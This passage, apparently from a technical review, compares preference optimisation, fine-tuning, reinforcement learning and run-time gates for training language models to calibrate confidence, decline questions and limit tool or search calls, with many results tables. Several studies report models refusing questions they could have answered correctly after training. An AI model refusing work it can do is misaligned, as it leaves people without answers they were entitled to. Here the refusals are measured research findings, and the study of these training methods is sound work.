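| Mistral-7B | 0.15 → 0.12 | 0.54 → 0.74 | 1% → 25% | 55% → 45% | 59% → 60% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.19 → 0.12 | 0.57 → 0.72 | 13% → 35% | 49% → 39% | 56% → 61% |
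| Llama-3-70B | 0.27 → 0.14 | 0.53 → 0.80 | 13% → 33% | 58% → 46% | 66% → 69% |
| Llama-3-8B chat | 0.23 → 0.12 | 0.59 → 0.72 | 3% → 8% | 62% → 57% | 64% → 63% |
| Llama-3-70B chat | 0.21 → 0.15 | 0.61 → 0.70 | 2% → 5% | 74% → 73% | 76% → 76% |

Before training, the listener could hardly distinguish right answers from wrong ones by their tone. After training, it was much better at this. The models also learned to decline questions, although no training example contained a refusal. These refusals lowered the base models' overall accuracy by 10 to 12 points. The declined questions were harder than average, but Llama-3-70B had answered 47% of them correctly before training, so it often refused questions it could have answered correctly. The chat models lost less accuracy because they declined far less often.

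Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also used DPO to train each model on answer pairs ranked only by correctness. Across six models, including a chat version of Mistral, ECE and AUROC each improved in four and got worse in two. Ranking by correctness alone therefore had no consistent effect on how well tone matched accuracy, which suggests that DPO does not always cause overconfidence.

People responded in much the same way as the listener model. Five crowd workers accepted or rejected answers that Mistral-7B gave before and after its training, and the researchers excluded questions whose answers the workers knew. Of just under 80 answers from each version, the workers accepted 32 wrong ones before training and 17 after, while the number of right answers they accepted hardly changed, from 31 to 30. The test was small, but the drop in accepted wrong answers was statistically significant.

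The method rewards the model for sounding certain when it is right, which sometimes makes it rude. When asked for the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor, the trained model added "Duh" to its answer of "December" and gave its confidence as 100%.

### Pairs that differ only in a number

LACIE's chosen and rejected responses can differ in their facts as well as their tone. *LoVeC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) isolates confidence by using the same sentences in both. Its models write long answers about people, places and other subjects, and give a confidence from 0 to 10 after each sentence. GPT-4o scored each sentence's factual accuracy against documents. The chosen response uses those scores as its confidences, and the rejected response replaces each score with a different random number.

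Llama-3-8B was first fine-tuned on the chosen responses to teach it the format, then trained further with either more SFT or DPO. The table gives Brier scores for rating fixed text.

| | Before training | SFT only | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildHallucinations (source of the training data) | 0.108 | 0.091 | 0.060 |
| Biographies | 0.209 | 0.166 | 0.090 |
| PopQA | 0.217 | 0.180 | 0.096 |

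DPO did better than SFT on all three datasets. On WildHallucinations, SFT raised a version of ECE adapted to graded scores from 0.060 to 0.152, while DPO lowered it to 0.050. *Know When You're Wrong* reports the opposite ranking, so neither loss is reliably better for calibration. The content of the preference pairs seems to matter more. The pairs in this study directly compare a good confidence level with a bad one, whereas when pairs compare two answers, any change in confidence is a side effect.

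The researchers report that the trained models' free-form answers kept their length and factual accuracy. Replacing GPT-4o with a copy of Llama that checked its own sentences made calibration slightly worse, though it was still better than with the strongest earlier method they tested.

The design has a weakness that would matter more for short factual questions. If 60% of a group of sentences are true and the model can't tell which, its confidence in each should be 6 out of 10. But true sentences would score 10 and false ones 0, so 6 would never be the preferred score in a training pair. When the correct score is 10, training also treats a rejected 9 as just as wrong as a rejected 0. This may be why, after DPO, the probabilities the model gave to neighbouring scores only partly followed numerical order.

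*Direct Confidence Alignment* uses similar preference pairs, but trains the model to match its stated confidence to the probability of its answer token, whether or not the answer is right. If a model answers "B" and states 80% confidence, but the token "B" had a probability of 97%, the chosen response is the same answer with the stated confidence changed to 97%. The gaps below are averages over four multiple-choice datasets, in percentage points.

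| | Gap before | Gap after | MMLU accuracy before | MMLU accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.9 | 5.0 | 72.4% | 72.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.0 | 48.9 | 55.9% | 48.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 38.7 | 44.0 | 39.9% | 49.8% |

Only Gemma improved, and both kinds of confidence were already mostly above 90% for it, so training may just have taught it to state high numbers more consistently. For Mistral, the gap more than doubled and accuracy fell on every dataset, including from 32.8% to 21.0% on TruthfulQA. Llama's accuracy rose on all four datasets. Accuracy changed even though both responses in each training pair gave the same answer, so training that targets only the stated number can also change a model's answers.

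Token probabilities are also a questionable target for stated confidence. Xiao and colleagues found that aligned models' token probabilities can be badly overconfident, and a model that reports them faithfully would pass the error on to the user. A developer would need to calibrate the probabilities before using them as labels.

### The missing measurements for tool use and retrieval

No study that uses preference pairs to teach tool use or retrieval appears to have measured calibration before and after training. Zeng and colleagues, for example, report only calls and accuracy after DPO. Xie and colleagues did measure calibration, but their pairs did not teach the model when to retrieve. On TriviaQA with retrieved documents, DPO lowered ECE from 0.158 to 0.123 and AUROC from 0.863 to 0.850.

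*The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on tools, but it uses RL instead of preference pairs. It compares three versions of Qwen2.5-3B, one without tools, one prompted to use a tool, and one trained by RL to use it. The table shows average stated confidence on questions that all three versions got wrong, so lower is better.

| | No tool | Prompted to use the tool | Trained to use the tool |
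|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, with search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA, with search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| AIME 2024, with Python | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| MATH-500, with Python | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Using search made the model more confident in its mistakes, while using Python made it less confident in them. Xuan and colleagues suggest that this is because a search nearly always returns something that looks relevant, while faulty code often produces an error message. If the same holds for preference-trained models, teaching a model to search less might reduce its overconfidence. K-DPO, however, reduced calls to Python, which might increase overconfidence even where accuracy rose.

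Looking up fewer answers can also worsen calibration, even if the model's stated confidence stays the same. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in every answer. Before training, it answers 50 questions unaided and gets 45 right. After training, it also answers 30 questions it used to look up, and gets 15 of those right. Its accuracy on unaided answers falls from 90% to 75%, so the ECE on those answers rises from 0 to 0.15.

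A developer can check whether DPO has changed the model's confidence estimates or only its willingness to answer unaided by requiring an unaided answer and a confidence on the same questions before and after training. If the confidences are the same but the model makes fewer tool calls, only its willingness has changed. If AUROC rises on those questions, the model's confidence has become a better guide to which answers it knows.

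## Preference optimisation compared with other methods

Developers have three main alternatives to direct preference optimisation (DPO). They can fine-tune a model on good examples, or train it by reinforcement learning (RL) with a reward that accounts for tool calls or abstention. They can also leave the weights unchanged and add a separate gate that decides at run time whether the system should search, answer or decline.

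| | What it needs | Main computing cost | How to change the threshold | Effect on accuracy so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | Good responses to known and unknown questions | Sampling and labelling | New labels and retraining | Often up, but with needless refusals or lost tool calls in some tests |
| DPO | Pairs that favour each option on some questions | Sampling and labelling | New pairs and retraining | Often a few points above SFT, with some large losses of refusals or useful calls |
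| RL | Questions with checkable answers, and working tools during training | Generating new responses at every step | New reward values and retraining | Large gains on tasks with several steps, some of which a call penalty can cost |
| Gate | A confidence score or a small classifier | Extra work on every user's question | Changing one number | Usually between never and always using the tool |

DPO saves computing time during training, but labelling can cancel the saving. If Zeng and colleagues sampled 1,024 solutions to each of the roughly 7,500 GSM8K training problems to make the K-DPO pairs, they generated about 7.7 million solutions. An RL run with their settings generates at most about 410,000 (200 steps of 128 problems, with 16 attempts at each), although those solutions are probably longer. For a 7-billion-parameter model, such a run took up to a day on 64 accelerators. Ten attempts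 per problem would have cut the labelling to about 75,000 solutions.

### Imitating good examples

*SMART* (Qian, Acikgoz et al., 2025) tried to reduce tool overuse with SFT alone. It used more than 3,000 questions involving mathematics, changing facts or vague user requests. GPT-4o split each question into steps, marked the steps that needed a tool, and wrote a reason for each decision. The available tools were running code, searching the web and asking the user. Five models then learned to imitate the resulting examples.

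Each cell below gives accuracy, then calls per question where the model had tools.

| | Mathematics, no tools | Mathematics, before SFT | Mathematics, after SFT | Changing facts, before SFT | Changing facts, after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 17.25% | 13.25%, 3.90 | 22.75%, 0.60 | 49%, 1.67 | 64%, 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.00% | 51.00%, 1.93 | 54.75%, 0.88 | 56%, 2.05 | 67%, 1.05 |
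| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 47.00% | 46.00%, 2.35 | 49.50%, 0.82 | 59%, 1.19 | 70%, 1.00 |
| Mistral-Small (24B) | 72.25% | 76.00%, 1.55 | 69.75%, 0.79 | 62%, 1.73 | 66%, 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70.00% | 67.50%, 3.53 | 72.50%, 0.94 | 63%, 2.08 | 66%, 1.01 |

Four of the five models got better at mathematics while making less than half as many tool calls. Mistral-Small lost 6.25 points, which is about two standard errors on what appears to be a 400-question test. It also scored lower than it had without tools, so losing useful calls was probably not the only cause. Imitating GPT-4o's reasoning may have hurt a model that was already good at mathematics.

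GPT-4o's labels were the same for a 7-billion-parameter model as for one ten times larger, so the models could learn which kinds of step tend to need a tool, but not which facts they themselves knew. When asked about facts that change over time, all five models settled at about one search per question.

Qian and colleagues did not train a DPO version. DiaTool-DPO tested both SFT and DPO, and further SFT nearly halved correct tool calls, while DPO preserved them. In the Idk experiment, DPO mainly made the model more willing to answer than it was after SFT.

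### Putting a price on tool calls

Zeng and colleagues also tested how RL affects tool use by training Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems with a reward that depended only on the final answer. During training, the 7-billion-parameter model went from making 2.2 tool calls per problem to making 6.8. For each problem, they had found the largest number of calls in any correct solution before RL. The trained models made more calls than the average of these maximums, so many of the extra calls were probably unnecessary.

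They then continued training with a balanced reward. A wrong answer still scored −1, but a right answer scored 1 minus 0.05 for each call. If one call raises accuracy from *p* to *q*, it pays when

$$q - p > 0.025\,q$$

At *q* = 90%, the call has to add only 2.25 percentage points, so the penalty mostly discourages calls that make almost no difference.

| Accuracy, then calls per problem | 7B, outcome only | 7B, balanced | 32B, outcome only | 32B, balanced |
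|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92.34%, 2.2 | 92.44%, 0.3 | 94.14%, 0.5 | 94.90%, 0.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 40.00%, 4.5 | 35.83%, 2.3 | 56.89%, 3.2 | 59.17%, 1.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 23.33%, 8.6 | 24.17%, 2.5 | 54.67%, 4.1 | 53.33%, 1.7 |

The 7B model's average number of calls fell by 66.7%, from 5.1 to 1.7. Zeng and colleagues report that the 32B model's average fell by 60.7%, from 2.8 to 1.1, but that model's three outcome-only figures average 2.6, not 2.8. Average accuracy fell by 1.1 points for the 7B model and rose by 0.6 for the 32B model. The 7B model's 4-point loss on AIME 2024 is too small to distinguish from noise on 30 problems.

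The penalty may have reduced the 7B model's accuracy by more than this. In a separate test of sampling settings, three 7B models averaged 55–60% accuracy with 4.7–5.1 calls, compared with 50.8% for the balanced model. The paper presents them as tests of the balanced reward, but the high number of calls suggests that they were trained without the penalty. If so, outcome-only training with the same sampling settings would be a fairer comparison. The results also don't show whether the balanced reward works better than K-DPO, because the two experiments started from different models.

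A small penalty can have a large effect under GRPO, the RL algorithm in most of these studies. GRPO samples a group of responses to each question and converts each reward $R_i$ into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose every response in a group is right, but half make no calls and half make two. With a penalty of 0.05 per call, the rewards are 1 and 0.9, and the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if half the answers were right and half were wrong. Zeng and colleagues used DAPO, a variant that skips groups in which every answer is right, so their penalty probably had a weaker effect.

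Rewards can also change how often a model calls a tool without improving its judgement about when to call it. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) describes tests with an image-zooming tool. After training without the tool, Qwen2.5-VL called it less often, both on questions it could answer unaided and on those it couldn't. When training included a bonus of 0.1 for right answers that used the tool, the model called it more often on both kinds of question. Qwen3-VL, which already knew how to use such a tool, changed much less.

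Developers can adapt a penalty on tool calls to task difficulty by allowing more calls on harder tasks. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) penalises only the calls beyond an allowance that grows with the number in a reference solution. Removing this penalty lowered the combined score on three benchmarks by about 9 points. The method needs a reference solution for every training task.

### Testing each question with and without search

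Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement*, argue that call penalties make models drop calls indiscriminately, because the reward does not depend on whether a call was necessary. Their method, AKBE, leaves the reward unchanged and adds examples to imitate. At every training step, the current model attempts each question several times with search and eight times without. The results determine the example:

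| | Right at least once without search | Never right without search |
|---|---|---|
| **Right at least once with search** | A right answer without search | The right answer with the fewest searches |
| **Never right with search** | A right answer without search | None |

The loss is the ordinary RL loss plus λ times an SFT loss on these examples. Setting λ to 0.05 worked best, and accuracy fell sharply above 0.2. Because the model generates its own examples at every step, the labels change with its knowledge boundary.

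The researchers compared AKBE with plain RL and with OTC-PO, which adds a call penalty to the reward. They also tried an offline version that took its examples from a fixed model that had already finished RL. Each cell gives the percentage of answers that matched exactly, followed by the number of searches per question.

| | Qwen3-4B, several facts | Qwen3-4B, one fact | Qwen2.5-7B, several facts | Qwen2.5-7B, one fact |
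|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RL | 45.4%, 3.16 | 55.0%, 1.41 | 43.2%, 3.77 | 54.0%, 1.05 |
| OTC-PO | 41.3%, 2.06 | 54.9%, 1.02 | 40.7%, 1.56 | 53.9%, 1.00 |
| AKBE, offline | 45.8%, 2.45 | 55.1%, 1.22 | 44.2%, 2.68 | 54.1%, 1.01 |
| AKBE | 46.8%, 2.60 | 55.9%, 1.16 | 45.2%, 2.94 | 54.6%, 1.00 |

The penalty lowered scores by 2 to 4 points on questions that combine several facts and by almost nothing on questions about one fact. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how much a search costs. On multi-fact questions, Qwen3-4B scored 5.6 points less with OTC-PO than with AKBE but made 0.54 fewer searches per question, so OTC-PO is better if a search costs more than about 10% of the value of a right answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, the threshold is only about 3%.

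AKBE was more accurate than plain RL and made fewer searches in all four comparisons. The paper's main reported gain for Qwen3-4B, 1.85 points, is an average across seven datasets, weighted equally. One of them, Bamboogle, appears to have only 125 questions, and the gain on it was 4.8 points. The average gain on the other six is 1.4 points.

These results don't show that AKBE taught the models to rely on memory. Qwen2.5-7B still averaged 1.00 searches on questions about one fact, so it probably searched once for nearly every question and learned only to avoid a second search. The labels also count a question as answerable from memory if just one of eight attempts without search succeeds. A model that is right 10% of the time without search has a 57% chance of meeting this standard, and it is then trained to imitate the lucky answer even if search would have been far more reliable. The low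 weight on the examples probably limits the harm.

In one ablation, the researchers removed the examples that used search, leaving only answers from memory. Accuracy on the harder questions fell to 43.6%, lower than with plain RL. This result is relevant to the design of preference pairs because K-DPO's pairs also lack examples that use search. The researchers did not test DPO, but the offline version's lower accuracy suggests that other methods that train on a fixed dataset may also be less accurate.

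### Rewards for declining

RL can also give abstention a value between those of right and wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1, declining earns *a* and a wrong answer costs *c*, answering has the higher expected reward when the model's chance of being right satisfies

$$p > \frac{a + c}{1 + c}$$

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used *a* = 0 and *c* = 1, which puts the threshold at 50%. Under GRPO, this reward doesn't need questions to be labelled as known or unknown. A single refusal has an advantage of +1.73 in a group with three wrong answers and −1.73 in a group with three right answers. If refusals scored −1 like wrong answers, all four responses in the first group would have an advantage of zero, so the model would learn nothing from them.

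The next table shows right and wrong answers as percentages of all questions, averaged over four datasets. R-tuning, the SFT method described earlier, here treats a question as unknown if the model never got it right in 256 attempts. RLKF is RL with the kind of reward model described earlier.

| Right, wrong | Llama-3.1-8B, from memory | Llama-3.1-8B, with retrieval | Qwen2.5-7B, from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
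| Before training | 32.1, 53.1 | 37.7, 54.1 | 22.7, 61.4 |
| R-tuning | 19.9, 33.5 | 40.1, 48.8 | 9.8, 11.3 |
| RLKF | 24.9, 34.7 | 37.0, 35.4 | 16.5, 39.1 |
| RL, refusals score −1 | 36.7, 63.3 | 52.2, 47.7 | 28.6, 70.6 |
| TruthRL, refusals score 0 | 31.0, 20.5 | 44.4, 18.8 | 18.6, 12.9 |

TruthRL gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than RLKF in all three columns. It also beat R-tuning on both counts with Llama. With Qwen, it gave nearly twice as many right answers as R-tuning, and its share of wrong answers was only 1.6 points higher. This is good evidence that RL can do better than SFT on refusals when the reward for refusing is between those for right and wrong answers.

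With the middle value, Llama answering from memory gave 5.7 points fewer right answers than with the ordinary reward, but also 42.8 points fewer wrong ones. The change is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least about an eighth as much harm as a right answer does good. With retrieval, that threshold is about a quarter. The main results do not include a DPO model. The closest comparison of DPO and RL on refusals is the Idk experiment, where PPO's truthful rate was about a point below DPO's on both datasets.

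A much lower threshold for answering can also produce many refusals. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer, so the best policy is to answer whenever the chance of being right exceeds 10%. In the version that did not check the model's reasoning, Qwen3-4B's right answers on TriviaQA rose from 33.7% to 41.2%, and its wrong answers fell from 65.9% to 18.8%. On SimpleQA, where it had answered only 2.7% of questions correctly before training, it declined about 94% afterwards.

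That model's mathematics scores fell from 62.5% to 55.0% on AIME 2024 and from 50.0% to 43.3% on AIME 2025, while MiMo-7B's rose by 10 points or more. Wang and colleagues suspect that their training data was lower in quality than the data used to train Qwen3. MiMo learned to decline to answer within about 40 steps and only later became much more accurate, so stopping training as soon as hallucinations levelled off would have missed most of the gain in correct answers.

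In practice, the reward values are a crude control, as the abrupt drop in answers in the earlier experiment with abstention rewards showed.

### Rewards for stated confidence

Another option is to reward the model for stating its confidence accurately. Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) takes the usual 1 or 0 for correctness and subtracts the squared difference between that outcome and the stated confidence, as in the Brier score. If the model is right with probability *p* and states a confidence *s*, its expected reward is

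$$p - p(1-s)^2 - (1-p)s^2$$

The average reward is highest when the stated confidence *s* equals the probability of being right *p*, where it is *p*². A model that is right 70% of the time earns 0.49 on average by stating 70%, but 0.40 by stating 100%. It can also earn more by choosing an answer that is more likely to be right. LoVeC's preference pairs could not favour an intermediate confidence level in this way.

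However, confidence rewards can lower AUROC, as noted earlier, and that would make a confidence cut-off less useful.

### Rewards for using the right source

A model with retrieval has to decide whether to answer and whether to rely on its own knowledge or the retrieved passages. Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Within?*, addressed this with KbPO, which extends GRPO with a reward for making the right choice. They counted the model as knowing an answer if it was right in at least three of five attempts without retrieval. A language model judged the retrieved passages and classified how the model being trained used them.

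| | The passages are useful | The passages are not useful |
|---|---|---|
| **The model knows the answer** | Combine memory and passages: +1 | Answer from memory: +0.2 |
| **It does not know the answer** | Rely on the passages: +1 | Decline: +0.5. Answer anyway: −1 |

The penalty for ignoring useful passages is 0.5. Every choice in the table is made after a search, so the scheme rewards using the results well rather than searching less.

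The paper's main measure is a failure rate, which is 100% minus the sum of the F1 score and the refusal rate. Across nine datasets, KbPO's failure rate averaged 64.3% with Qwen2.5-3B and 58.0% with the 7B version, compared with 72.2% and 69.3% for Search-R1, which uses RL with a reward for the final answer. But this measure counts every refusal as a success, so a model that always declined would have a failure rate of zero. With the 3B model, KbPO had an average F1 of 21.6% and a refusal rate of 14.1%. Search-R1's F1 and refusal rate add up to 27.8%, so its F1 was higher than KbPO's unless it declined more than 6% of questions.

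The extra reward did help within KbPO itself. When the researchers removed it, average F1 on five datasets fell from 28.1 to 20.8.

*KbSD* (Feng, Jiang and Wu, 2026) added self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that also sees how often the model gets the question right, how good the passages are and which behaviour is best. The model learns to reproduce the copy's reasoning token by token without this extra information. The failure rate fell to 47.6% for the 3B model and 41.2% for the 7B model. The paper does not report F1 and refusals separately, so the improvement could come from more right answers, more refusals or both. In one of the paper's examples, the model searched ten times for an answer that was already in the question.

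### Deciding at run time

A gate leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it cannot damage internal knowledge, and developers can remove it if it performs badly. It is also the easiest method to adjust. If search is right 90% of the time and the penalty for searching rises from 0.1 to 0.3 of a right answer, the model should search only when its chance of answering correctly from memory is below 60%, down from 80%. The developer can make this change to a gate by editing one number, but with DPO would have to relabel every question between 60% and 80% and train again.

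The Knowledge Boundary Model described earlier is a gate of this kind, and it cut the number of searches far more than it cut the time taken. The delay from each decision matters more for agents, because an agent that makes ten calls needs up to ten decisions.

Gates that use a confidence cut-off also need scores that are not all extreme. SFT produced such scores in Xie and colleagues' experiment, so developers may get better results by training confidence first and then adding a gate.

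### Choosing a method

If the price of a tool changes often, or different users accept different risks, a gate is the best place to start. It also gives the developer a baseline that any retrained model should beat.

SFT is a sensible first step for a model that rarely declines or can't format a tool call. Where possible, the examples should be the model's own responses, labelled according to what it knows. DPO can then correct a specific remaining mistake, such as inventing tools or refusing easy questions. It suits developers who can't run tools throughout training but can collect preference pairs favouring each option, such as answering directly, calling a tool or declining. Adding an SFT term to the DPO loss lowers the risk that the model will stop declining when it should.

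RL suits tasks with several steps and answers that a program can check. Among the methods here, AKBE has the best evidence that it reduces search calls without losing accuracy. For refusals, TruthRL's reward did better than SFT on the same models. Neither result shows that RL beats training on well-designed preference pairs.

SFT or DPO before RL can help because RL only reinforces behaviour that the model already samples. A group of 16 responses has a 15% chance of containing a refusal if the model declines 1% of the time, and an 81% chance if it declines 10% of the time. The RL reward should then include a penalty for tool calls and credit for declining, since the final RL stage in Tülu 3 reduced abstention. Running DPO after RL takes less compute to fix a habit that RL created, but in *The Reasoning Trap* it also removed about half of the model's gains on tool tasks.
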